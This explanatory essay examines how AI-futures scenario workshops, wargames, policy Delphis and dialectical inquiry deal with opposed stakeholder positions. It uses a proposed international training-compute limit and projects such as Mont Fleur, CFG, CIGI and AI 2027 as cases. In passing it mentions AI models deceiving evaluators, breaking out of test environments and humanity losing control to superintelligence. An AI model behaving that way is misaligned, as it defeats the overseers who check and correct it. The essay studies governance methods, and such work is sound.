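# How scenario exercises about AI futures handle opposed stakeholder positions

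## What scenario exercises are, and what their participants disagree about

A scenario exercise is an organised event in which a group works out how some part of the future might go. Armies, governments, companies and research institutes run them, and researchers have recently run them on the development of advanced AI and attempts to govern it. Participants usually disagree with one another or play characters who do.

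Such a group produces a scenario, which is a description of future events that are possible but not necessarily likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. "The United States and China sign a limit on AI training in 2029, and a Chinese laboratory secretly breaks it" is a scenario. Adding "there is a 5% chance that" to the beginning makes it a forecast, which the forecaster can get wrong. Events in 2029 can't refute the original scenario, because the group never claimed that it would happen.

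Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, distinguishes workshops, in which participants explore a range of futures together as a team, from wargames, which put them in opposing roles. Games also differ in size. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe decision games, which take an hour or two and consist of a prompt and some questions about what the participants would do. Full-scale wargames are much larger, and can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Between these is the tabletop exercise, a facilitated game of a few hours in which participants in roles respond to an unfolding scenario. Intelligence Rising, the AI game that Gruetzemacher and his co-authors run, is a tabletop exercise.

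Specialists disagree about whether a game can serve as a forecast. Rubel (2019) argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that a war game "can never be truly predictive", because thousands of small accidents can keep a good decision from producing a good result. Schwabe (1994) likewise writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that a good game yields understanding but does not solve the problem. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, does use players' decisions as forecasts. If management's offer leads to a strike in four sessions out of five, he predicts an 80% chance of a strike. He and Rubel disagree less than they seem to, since Armstrong is forecasting one decision in a well-defined conflict and Rubel is writing about the course of a war. AI exercises that run through a decade of imagined history are closer to Rubel's case.

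The two formats have separate origins. Prussian officers developed the wargame in the late 18th century to teach strategy, with two teams fighting over a board (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*). Later designers added diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, helped pioneer the written scenario in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell built its own planning method on his work. Shell then came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors, which made the technique popular in business. By the 1990s researchers were applying both formats to civilian policy, including climate change. In July 2017 three researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried out a role-play about AI strategy, which developed into Intelligence Rising.

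### Facts, values and interests

Two people may disagree about whether governments should slow down AI development, but their yes-or-no answers show very little about why they disagree.

Two participants may disagree about take-off, the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If one expects that to take months and the other expects decades, they disagree about a fact, even though nobody can check it yet. They may instead agree about take-off but differ in their values, for instance over whether a lower chance of disaster justifies slower progress and a longer wait for new medicines. Or they may agree on all of this but have opposed interests, because one of them works for the company that would have to stop while a rival is ahead. In that case they are at odds over who controls the technology and who profits from it.

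In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, Parson (1996) borrows the environmental scholar William Clark's image of the earth as a garden, which helps distinguish facts from values. What kind of garden is possible is a question of fact, and what kind we want is a question of values. Interests enter when several gardeners have a claim to the same plot. Parson adds that the parties' interests are seldom wholly opposed and are usually partly shared and partly conflicting.

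Evidence can in principle settle a disagreement over facts, but not one between people who accept the same evidence and weigh the outcomes differently. A conflict of interests ends in a bargain or in one side getting its way. An organiser who mistakes either of these last two for a disagreement over facts can spend a whole day presenting data that the participants already accept.

Real positions rarely rest on facts alone or values alone, though. Armstrong separates conflicts in which the parties have opposing objectives, such as the buyer and seller of a car, from those in which they share an objective but differ over strategy. His example of a shared objective is reducing teenage pregnancies, where some people want the state to hand out free condoms and others want it to stop supporting teenage mothers. In principle this is a factual question about which policy works, but values very likely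 play a part too.

Interests also affect how people read the facts. Armstrong reports an experiment in which 47 pairs of subjects learned which side of a legal case they would play before they read about the case, and another 47 pairs learned afterwards. The two groups reached different outcomes from the same description.

### An example: a limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run roughly measures how much computing went into a model. Sixteen H100s, a type of specialised AI chip, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold. The upper one is about a third of the 3×10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near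 the state of the art in August 2025. Suppose Washington and Beijing sat down to negotiate this limit.

The two delegations might agree on many of the facts, and could probably draft a joint paragraph on the dangers of AI without much trouble. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators and break out of test environments, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in the Indian Express interview *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Heads of American AI companies have raised much the same concerns.

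The talks would then turn to chips. When American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to talk about risks and the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its restrictions on chip supplies, according to Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех*, a Russian newspaper report of May 2026. That dispute is still open. Before the summit of September 2026, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. A cap on training would intensify the dispute, because the United States could no longer use its larger chip supply to train bigger models, and China could no longer catch up by doing the same. If the export controls stayed in place, China would also remain short of chips for everything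 else. Both governments could therefore accept the whole paragraph on dangers and still refuse to sign.

They might also differ over values, meaning how much economic and medical benefit they would give up for a given reduction in risk. The size of this difference is hard to judge from outside, because neither has had to say how much they would give up.

The two governments' actual agreements fit this picture. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the September summit produced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a date in November for further talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that the two leaders agreed in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how that would work, and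 Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time. Both agreements address a shared danger, and neither redistributes any chips.

### Stakeholders and roles

A stakeholder is a real person or organisation that affects AI development or is affected by it. A stakeholder's position is what they expect to happen, want to happen or demand from others. If a Chinese official tells a workshop that Beijing wants the export controls lifted, the organisers have heard Beijing's position from someone who speaks for Beijing.

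A role is the actor that a participant plays in a game, whatever the participant's own position. If a British civil servant plays the president of China and makes a demand, the organisers learn what the civil servant guesses the president would demand, though the guess may be excellent. Avin and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that their players act "according to their model of that actor".

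Participants in a scenario exercise may represent countries that none of them come from. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) describes a July 1995 exercise in which 25 participants from 16 countries formed four teams, which acted as the senior policy-makers of the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. Parson's list of the participants' nationalities includes no Russians or Chinese. Such an exercise can reveal unnoticed weaknesses in a proposed agreement, but it can't establish what the Russian or Chinese government would have accepted.

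The quality of the guess also varies by role. Avin and colleagues noticed that many of their players had at least some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but not of what technology executives or the heads of AI laboratories care about and can do. This is awkward for a game about AI, because their decisions are among those it is supposed to explore.

The instructions contain another ambiguity. An organiser can tell players to do what they themselves would do in the actor's place, or what they think the real person would do. Armstrong cites research in which this choice substantially changed the outcome. He does not claim to know which is better, and advises running some sessions each way and trusting the results less where they diverge.

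Some organisers invite real officials and executives rather than having others play them, but Parson describes the problems this tends to cause. People with authority over an issue arrive with established positions and with relationships to the others in the room. They may refuse to accept the hypothetical premises, act to strengthen views they need to defend elsewhere, or withhold and distort information. Playing a role makes it easier to try out an idea without being committed to it afterwards. Organisers therefore have to choose between knowledgeable participants who speak guardedly and role-players who speak more freely but may be guessing.

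### When a game suits the problem

Avin and colleagues list five conditions under which a role-play is worth the trouble. They take the first three from Parson and the last two from Armstrong:

1. Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors.
2. The choices open to those actors are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.
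4. People expect large changes.
5. The decision-makers are in conflict.

AI governance easily meets Parson's three conditions. An American limit on training achieves little if Chinese laboratories carry on training, much as the effect of an American carbon tax, in one of Parson's examples, depends on how oil exporters respond. The available moves are also unclear. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories with continuing access to training. As Zhao points out in The Indian Express, neither American nor Chinese rules currently provide for this, so a designer who took the permitted moves from existing law would have left it out. Games can help to find such omissions. Parson retells a story from the economist Thomas Schelling about a military exercise on a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, in which a planner realised that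 Tehran held ten times more usable jet fuel than anyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene. Many organisations are also involved, since a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need the cooperation of laboratories, chip makers, data-centre operators and inspectors in more than one country.

The expectation of large changes is more troublesome, because whether AI will bring them soon is one of the facts in dispute. The reasoning behind the expectation is sound enough, since a forecaster can extrapolate from past cases if little is going to change, and does not need a game. Avin and colleagues concede that their game, which covers between 4 and 16 years, assumes fairly rapid progress that is "in no way certain", and they tell players so in every debriefing. Someone who expects a slow take-off could reasonably reply that the choice of method already favours the other side.

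The presence of conflict favours games for two separate reasons. Armstrong's reason is accuracy, because he thinks experts are probably better at identifying what should happen in a conflict than what will. Avin and colleagues like games because friction between players brings out ideas and unlikely outcomes that a cooperative discussion would miss.

Armstrong adds a condition that is not on their list, which is that role-playing works best when only a few parties interact, ideally two, because a crowd of different viewpoints is hard to imitate. He points to the mock conventions at which an American university tried to predict presidential nominees, with students standing in for states and interest groups. Over the period he could compare, the conventions and opinion polls each picked the right candidate 8 times out of 12. AI governance fits Armstrong's condition poorly. Avin and colleagues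 mention governments, companies, militaries, campaigners, artists and criminals as actors who will shape AI, and their structured game has room for eight players in four organisations. The condition is also in some tension with Parson's requirement of many organisations, because Armstrong wants correct predictions, while Parson excluded prediction from the goals of his climate exercise and wanted to find overlooked options. On these conditions, AI games have a good claim to be useful for finding overlooked options and a weaker one for prediction.

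### Three treatments of opposition

Organisers can handle opposed positions in three ways. First, they can have the participants negotiate until everyone accepts a common story or set of stories. The risk, which Parson saw in expert panels, is that participants may water down their statements until nobody objects and nobody learns much. Second, they can keep the rival judgements separate, so that someone who expects take-off in months and someone who expects it in decades each keep their own estimate. This preserves the disagreement but may not explain it, since a survey, as Avin notes, records what people think but not why. Third, they can assign the positions to players, let the players act on them and see what follows. In the case of the training limit, a player could sign the treaty, break it in secret and find out how the others respond.

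## Workshops that seek one set of scenarios all sides accept

A workshop that wants a single set of scenarios from people who disagree usually borrows its procedure from business. Avin notes that participatory futures workshops reflect corporate scenario planning, which was originally less open to outsiders. A company's planners at least share an employer. Stakeholders in AI have much less in common, but the steps are the same:

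1. The participants list driving forces, meaning anything that could change how the future goes. For AI these might include chip supply, public opinion and the automation of AI research.
2. They rank each force by how much it matters and by how uncertain it is.
3. They choose the two forces that combine high impact with high uncertainty, which planners call critical uncertainties. Forces that matter but are fairly predictable go into every story as background.
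4. They give each critical uncertainty two opposite outcomes, which produces a grid with four cells, and write a story for each cell that explains how the world got there.
5. They check each story for plausibility. Could each event really follow from the one before, and would the actors have a reason to do what the story has them do? If not, they rewrite the story or drop it.

Participants have to make their first concessions in the second and third steps, because a participant's main worry may hardly come up again if it isn't among the final two uncertainties. Organisers can include more uncertainties, but each extra yes/no question doubles the number of combinations. Two questions give 4, three give 8 and nine give 512, which is too many to read in practice.

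The chosen uncertainties should also be independent. If one largely determines the other, some cells will be nearly impossible and the group will have to write stories that nobody believes. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, faced this problem when it wrote *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). Its staff started with 25 driving forces and kept nine. They set aside a public backlash against AI because it would mostly work by changing other forces on the list, such as the chance of a treaty. They also set aside job losses because these would largely follow from how autonomous AI systems become.

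### A grid for AI

A workshop on the training limit that chose the speed of take-off and the degree of international coordination as its axes would first need to define the ends of each axis. Otherwise, people would agree on the grid while meaning different things by it. CFG's definitions are a useful model. CFG counts a take-off as discontinuous if a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in less than a month. It counts an agreement as multilateral if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt binding restrictions on models above some threshold. The grid below uses a looser definition of a fast take-off so that more people can find their own expectations in it.

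| | Binding international limit | No binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast take-off (under a year)** | Inspectors find a laboratory whose models have begun to do its research. The treaty's members have a few weeks to decide whether to shut it down. | One company or government pulls ahead within months. Its rivals can steal the model, sabotage the data centres or accept a subordinate position. |
| **Gradual take-off (ten years or more)** | Governments revise the limit every few years. Companies lobby for exemptions, and some countries cheat a little at a time. | Many countries reach similar abilities at about the same time. Disputes over jobs, trade and weapons build up, and no single event forces a negotiation. |

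The grid handles two factual disputes well. Someone who expects take-off in months and someone who expects it in decades can each find their own future in it, and can work on the other's without giving up their forecast. This can be productive, because a supporter of the treaty who has always imagined a gradual take-off then has to ask whether an inspection body that takes a year to decide would be any use in the top row.

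But the grid leaves out most of what the American and Chinese governments would argue about. A treaty that keeps the American chip export controls and a treaty that lifts them both belong in the left-hand column, although China might sign only the second. The grid also doesn't show who would want to live in each future. Two people can write the bottom-left story together even if one thinks the delay to new medicines is justified and the other thinks it is a disaster.

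CFG treats whether developers can control what they build as a separate uncertainty. It calls this scalable alignment, meaning a method that makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can no longer check the work. The top-right story might end with one enormously powerful government if such a method exists, or with no human in charge if it doesn't. Participants who expect different endings would share a cell while disagreeing about whether humanity keeps control of its future.

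The grid has no row for someone who thinks AI progress is about to stall, because both rows assume a take-off. The axes are also not quite independent. A fast take-off leaves governments little time to negotiate, while a serious accident during a slower one might prompt them to do so. The top-left cell is therefore probably harder to reach than the others, though it takes up a quarter of the grid.

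### Mont Fleur

The classic case of political opponents writing scenarios together comes from South Africa. It took place after Nelson Mandela left prison in February 1990 and the government legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and other movements, but before the first elections open to all races in April 1994. Companies had already sponsored scenarios about the country's future. For example, the mining group Anglo American commissioned a set with a "High Road" and a "Low Road", according to Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa*.

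The new exercise came from the left. In 1991 the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise another conference on the economy and decided to try scenarios instead. He and the political scientist Vincent Maphai consulted members of the ANC and of the Pan Africanist Congress, a rival liberation movement, and put together a team of 22. It included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni from the ANC's economics department, a Pan Africanist Congress economist, a trade union official, a senior manager from the Chamber of Mines and the chairman of a large retail company. All took part in a personal capacity. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner at Shell, facilitated the exercise and later wrote an introduction to Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), named after the conference centre near Cape Town where the team met.

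The team held three workshops of three days each between September 1991 and March 1992. They first had to agree on what was wrong with the country. They then came up with 30 stories about its future, including ones about a revolution, right-wing revolts and a free-market utopia. Checks for plausibility and internal consistency left nine, which the team cut to four by the end of the second workshop.

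They organised the four around three questions instead of a grid:

- Will the negotiations produce a settlement? If not, the result is *Ostrich*, in which the white government forms an alliance with moderates, represses the resistance that follows and probably ends up back at the negotiating table in a worse position.
- Will the transition be quick and decisive? If not, the country gets *Lame Duck*, a long coalition full of vetoes that tries to please everyone and scares off investors.
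- Will the new government's policies be sustainable? If not, the story is *Icarus*, and a huge spending spree ends in economic collapse.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the country gets *Flight of the Flamingos*, in which growth starts slowly but averages nearly 5% a year over the period, and political participation is broad. Each "no" ends the sequence, so the three questions produce four stories instead of eight. This suits a country in the middle of a negotiation, because asking about the new government's budget makes sense mainly if the negotiation produces a new government.

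The participants had to agree on what could happen, even if they disagreed about what they wanted. Kahane writes that the core of such a conversation has no place for "positions or values", and that members have to persuade the others that their stories are plausible. One early story, in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa, failed because it was implausible, and nobody had to say whether they would have welcomed the Red Army. The rule also made awkward ideas easier to raise. An ANC member proposed a story called "Growth through Repression", a play on the party's slogan "Growth through Redistribution", and Kahane thinks the discussion that followed would have had no place in an ordinary left-wing party debate.

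The team still "agreed to differ" on what would follow the successful decade in the *Flamingos* scenario. Some members expected it to prepare the way for a more radical left-wing programme, others expected freer markets, and others thought that South Africans might be happy to stay where they were. The team also admitted that it could not say which compromises were necessary for a settlement and which would lead to *Lame Duck*, or how much social spending would turn *Flamingos* into *Icarus*. Members could all condemn *Lame Duck* without agreeing on how many vetoes would lead to it. The governing National Party wanted vetoes in any coalition government, while the ANC wanted the winner to take everything.

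The team published the stories as a newspaper insert, made a 30-minute video and presented the results to more than fifty groups. Kahane says the ideas were not new and the project did not resolve the crisis, but he credits it with creating personal connections and a shared vocabulary. F. W. de Klerk, the president, reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich." Kahane also says that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks, though he doesn't name it. He ran the workshops and went on to work as a consultant in the same field, so he has a stake in how the project is judged.

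The team was remarkably broad, but he concedes one serious gap, the absence of anyone from the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in South African politics. The published list of participants doesn't identify anyone as a member of the National Party either, which was then in government, although the retail chairman sat on the president's economic advisory council.

The South African news site Daily Maverick, an independent source, found in retrospect that *Flight of the Flamingos* foresaw the growth and careful budgets of the Mandela and Mbeki years "with some accuracy". This is a journalist's passing verdict, not an evaluation of the method. It is also hard to know how much of the story's accuracy was foresight, because two people who helped write it later managed the country's money. Manuel became finance minister in 1996, and Mboweni later ran the central bank. The story may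 have come true because they had already decided in favour of prudent budgets.

### Who writes the AI scenarios

Recent AI projects gave the people they consulted much less control over the stories than the Mont Fleur team had. CFG's staff, who worked from August 2024 to April 2025, turned their nine uncertainties into yes/no questions, discarded combinations of answers they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. They then revised these into five storylines with alternative endings, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

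CFG consulted 20 experts, 18 of whom it lists by name. They came from academia, civil society and government, and CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry to stay independent of commercial interests. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and joined feedback sessions in November. CFG's staff then grouped the comments, checked them for consistency and decided what to change. The experts could challenge the stories, but CFG had chosen the main uncertainties before they saw the draft.

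One disagreement did change the structure of the scenarios. CFG had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict, but some feedback pointed to a long standoff among several powers, so the staff wrote both endings. They considered attaching likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it, so readers can't tell which ending the experts found more convincing.

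Supporters of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run, have more reason to complain. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but large-scale misuse does not follow. Its staff say they didn't consider this combination unlikely, but left it out because misuse matters more for policy and they wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Supporters of open models tend to expect this future, and the companies that release such models had no one in the expert group to argue for it. CFG also left out futures with an arms race but no automated AI research, because it judged that the race would not happen without such research. A reader who thinks the race has already begun might well object.

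In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) report on a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Their think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), ran it with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Unlike CFG, CIGI wanted industry to take part.

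The participants did not invent the scenarios, however. The authors adapted the published scenarios from a background paper that participants received beforehand. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five possible rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three patterns of competition among developers, which gives 30 combinations. They picked five, favouring extreme cases because they thought these were harder to handle and more neglected. In the mildest, AI progress stalls. In the second, AI stops just short of matching humans in everything and could jump ahead at any moment. The other three involve superintelligence. In one, two or more rivals each control their own; in another, a single actor controls the only one; and in the last, nobody is in control.

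The set includes futures that its authors don't expect. They think humans are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence that arrives in the next few years, but they wrote two scenarios in which humans do, because some companies and policy-makers are aiming for that. They call the stall "highly unrealistic" and include it as a lower bound. This is a fair way to treat views they reject, but it falls short of agreement. An executive who expects to control superintelligence would find that outcome in the set, but also several warnings that it probably won't happen.

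Participants could comment on a draft, and the authors note that the final text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. An appendix summarises the discussions, including some of the disagreements. In the scenario where an American company controls the only superintelligence, some participants thought it might solve all our problems. Others replied that many global problems persist because of politics and would remain however many good ideas there were. When China was the sole controller, participants identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. The two scenarios assume the same technology and concentration of power but differ in which country is in charge, and participants explicitly appealed to Western values and Canada's alliance with the United States. People's values seem to come back into the discussion quickly once they move from whether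 a scenario could happen to what it would mean.

The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what others said but not reveal who said it. The appendix therefore refers only to "some participants", without numbers or affiliations, so readers cannot check whether the intelligence officials disagreed with the industry representatives. The clearest sign of a difference between the two groups is one person's remark that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks".

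### AI 2027: one story by a small team

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, by contrast did not try to get opposing stakeholders to accept *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario tells one detailed story with two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down and keeps control.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario's content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. More than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of different people, informed the scenario, and the group has run its exercise over 30 times in total. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the story, the last period for which the writers consider their predictions anywhere close to robust, because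 they expect governments to contemplate extreme moves after that. The games therefore cover the part of the story where the writers trust their extrapolations least.

Hundreds of people also reviewed the text. The published acknowledgements include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about the current approach to AI, but this shows only that he gave feedback, which the authors were free to ignore. The authors also offer $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and they would like to bet against anyone who disagrees with a forecast. One early reviewer, David Abecassis, wrote his own branch of the story. Offering to bet only makes sense if the authors are claiming that some events are likely, so *AI 2027* is partly a forecast, and readers can compare it with what happens.

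These projects are less independent than their different formats suggest. CFG's experts included Cass-Beggs and da Mota from CIGI, as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI Futures Project, which thanks one of CFG's authors for reviewing *AI 2027*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* in February 2026, and two of its authors had contributed to CFG's scenarios. CFG and CIGI both describe a slowdown, a contest between the United States and China, and a loss of control. That resemblance is weaker evidence of broad agreement because people who wrote one set of scenarios also commented on drafts of the other.

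### Does agreement make scenarios bland?

One objection to seeking agreement is that people will agree only once somebody has removed everything contentious. Avin observes that when governments collect expert advice on AI, they tend to leave out areas of great uncertainty or disagreement, even though these may need the most attention. He is not writing about scenario workshops, but the pressures are much the same. Kahane more or less concedes the objection when he writes that Mont Fleur "did not deal with the differences among the participants".

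Defenders of the method can reply that an agreed set can still include contentious futures, because agreeing that a scenario is plausible is much easier than agreeing on a policy. Suppose one participant thinks a fast take-off has a 60% chance and another thinks it has a 5% chance. If both regard anything above 3% as plausible, they can accept the scenario without changing their minds. The first might still want to stop large training runs immediately, while the second might want to fund some monitoring.

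If acceptance requires so little, a reader learns very little from it. It shows that nobody's estimate is below 3%, but not the gap between 5% and 60%, which is most of the dispute. Agreement is informative only if somebody had previously refused to take the scenario seriously.

Mont Fleur does well by this standard. The team put *Ostrich* together ten days after white voters had overwhelmingly backed reform in a referendum, when most observers expected an interim government within months. The team thought most audiences would have rejected the story then, but by the time they published it, readers could recognise parts of it in the news. Business leaders had worried about populist spending for years, but *Icarus* was a surprise because several of the left's most influential economists had written it, warning their own side that government money could not end poverty quickly.

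These examples also show that plausibility and policy are harder to separate than the reply suggests. The Mont Fleur team agreed that armed revolution, continued minority rule, tightly restricted majority rule and socialism could not work in the circumstances, though all four had strong advocates. Similarly, people who agree that a spending spree would end in collapse have come close to agreeing not to have one. This overlap made the exercise less bland, but also less neutral than its rule suggests, since a committed revolutionary would have seen his programme rejected as a matter of facts and logic.

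The AI sets also avoid blandness, but their participants had to commit to less. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make a strong recommendation, that governments prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, but the people at the workshop did not have to put their names to it. In an AI equivalent of *Icarus*, the head of a laboratory would tour the country with a story in which the laboratory's own safety measures fail, or a campaigner for a pause would present one in which the pause gives the lead to a secret military programme. Neither CFG nor CIGI asked this of its participants.

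Other organisers do not try to produce a common set. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) covers three days of discussions, scenario exercises and simulations run by an American nonprofit, and reports where people remained divided. Officials who had worked on AI in the White House under Biden and under Trump agreed about what was at stake, but not about how much risk to accept. One thought the evidence of continued progress justified measures such as export controls, and the other wanted policy to stay flexible because the technology could develop in several ways. Both could probably accept all four cells of the take-off grid without having to say how likely they thought each one was, and the second might even cite them as an argument for flexibility.

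## Methods that keep rival judgements separate

Accepting a scenario commits people to very little, so an organiser who wants to know where they differ has to ask them for more. In some methods, participants give ratings and arguments. In others, they give a complete rival plan, a set of judgements about cause and effect, or a probability. Participants can finish any of these exercises without agreeing.

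### The policy Delphi

An ordinary Delphi is an anonymous survey in rounds. A small team sends a questionnaire to a panel of experts, summarises the answers and sends the summary back so that each expert can reconsider. The rounds are meant to continue until the answers stop changing much, but Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, point out that organisers seldom repeat the questionnaire more than once or twice, and often ask for a single figure without written reasons for extreme answers. If half of a panel expects superintelligence in 2030 and the other half in 2070, the median is 2050, a date that nobody on the panel expects.

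Murray Turoff, an American operations researcher, introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 because he thought committees had become bad at debating policy. A committee large enough to represent every interest ran out of time, and its junior members could not advocate anything without first clearing it with their supervisors. His method, described in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), is meant to draw out "the strongest possible opposing views" from ten to fifty people before a smaller committee meets. Turoff argues that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees", so the panel has no expert answer to converge on. The decision-maker wants to see every option with the evidence for and against it, and may even request a design that makes consensus unlikely.

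The process has six stages:

1. The organisers formulate the issue.
2. They and the respondents list the options.
3. Respondents vote, which separates the points everyone accepts from the ones that divide them.
4. Respondents who disagree give their reasons.
5. The whole panel rates those reasons.
6. Respondents vote on the options again.

This would take five rounds if done strictly. Most organisers cut this to three or four by writing out the obvious options themselves and asking for votes and reasons together in the first round. Anything a respondent adds later then gets less scrutiny than the organisers' own material, which is a problem if the aim was to find overlooked options.

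Turoff uses four rating scales, two for options and two for arguments. The examples below apply them to the training limit.

| Scale | Grades | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability of an option | Very desirable, desirable, undesirable, very undesirable | Lift chip export controls for any country that signs the limit |
| Feasibility of an option | Definitely feasible, possibly feasible, possibly unfeasible, definitely unfeasible | The same option |
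| Importance of an argument | Very important, important, slightly important, unimportant | "Signatories would secretly train larger models" |
| Confidence in an argument | Certain, reliable, risky, unreliable | The same argument |

The scales have no neutral grade because Turoff thinks neutral answers are of little use in a policy debate, but respondents can always decline to judge.

Rating desirability and feasibility on separate scales helps distinguish disagreements that people mix together in conversation. A Chinese official might rate lifting the export controls as very desirable but unfeasible, because Washington would refuse. An American official might rate it as feasible but very undesirable. Separate ratings make it clear that new evidence on whether Congress would consent could affect only their disagreement about feasibility. Turoff found that options with such split ratings usually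 prompted much discussion and sometimes led people to invent new options.

The ratings do not distinguish values from interests, though. Turoff concedes that organisers can judge how acceptable an option is only if they can tell whether respondents disagree because they are uncertain about its consequences or because they have something to gain. He adds that people are not always aware of their own motives.

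Jerry Schneider, who used the method on highway planning in Seattle, proposed a measure of polarisation. For each item, the organisers calculate the average rating in every subgroup, find the difference between each pair of averages and add up the differences. Suppose officials, laboratory staff and campaigners give an option average ratings of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, where 1 is very desirable and 4 is very undesirable. The differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the polarisation is 4. If the averages are 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 instead, the polarisation is 0.4. The overall average is 2.5 in both cases if the groups are the same size, so a report that gave only that figure would make strong disagreement look like indifference. The measure misses disagreement within a subgroup, because opposing ratings cancel out in the subgroup's average.

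A tally like this could have shown readers of the Ottawa workshop report whether the officials and the industry representatives differed, without naming anyone.

Anonymity in a policy Delphi is also meant to let people change their minds. Turoff lists familiar problems of committees, including the difficulty of contradicting a superior in public and the reluctance to abandon a position already taken. He recommends a procedure in which even the organisers can't match answers to names. An employee of an AI laboratory could then concede that the company's safety measures might fail. Respondents would have to trust the procedure, however, and a distinctive argument may still identify its author.

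Strong feelings among respondents are a reason to run more rounds. Turoff describes a type of respondent who can't imagine that intelligent people disagree with him. After seeing the first votes, this respondent assumes that the others misunderstood the problem and writes a few comments to correct them. He realises that they have a case only when their arguments come back in the third round, and he then begins to argue carefully. A fourth round is therefore useful, because respondents then have good arguments to react to. Turoff bases this on his experience of running Delphis and cites no experiment. He has also seen panels start in agreement and end in disagreement as people discovered that an issue was less simple than they had thought, an outcome that would count as a failure in an ordinary Delphi.

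An early case was a 1970 study of civil defence by RAND and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, an agency in the US president's executive office. Knowing that the respondents already disagreed, the organisers asked them to choose between phrases such as "should" and "should not" and to write the strongest arguments on the various sides of an issue. The first questionnaire contained about seventy items, and respondents generated roughly eight times as much material. Organisers have to condense such material, and they can easily bias the result by how they edit comments or which items they drop. Even honest editing can affect the result, because votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording.

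### Dialectical inquiry

Dialectical inquiry, which the management researcher Richard Mason proposed in 1969 and developed with Ian Mitroff, requires each side to produce a whole plan. A policy Delphi collects arguments one at a time, so it may never show whether one side's arguments form a workable plan.

Two groups receive the same data. One draws up a plan and writes down the assumptions it depends on. The other builds an opposing plan on opposing assumptions. The groups then debate in front of the decision-makers, or just with each other if they are making the decision themselves. The final plan should rest on whichever assumptions survive the debate.

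Suppose one group defends a treaty that monitors large AI training runs and bans the largest, while another defends a plan without a treaty. Both start from the fact that sixteen H100 chips reach the treaty's monitoring threshold in about a week. The ban starts at a hundred times that much computing. The first group calculates that a cheat would need 1,600 chips to break the ban within a week, and assumes that inspectors can find a data centre of that size. The second group calculates that a cheat could run sixteen chips for about two years, and assumes that nobody would find the chips. Both calculations are correct, so the groups can stop arguing about the number and ask what inspectors could detect, and whether a cheat would bother with a model that took two years to train.

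Devil's advocacy is a simpler alternative to dialectical inquiry, in which one group makes a plan and a critic attacks it. The management researcher Richard Cosier points out that the fundamental difference is that only dialectical inquiry requires somebody to propose an alternative plan. He suggests that criticism alone may be enough to get the benefits.

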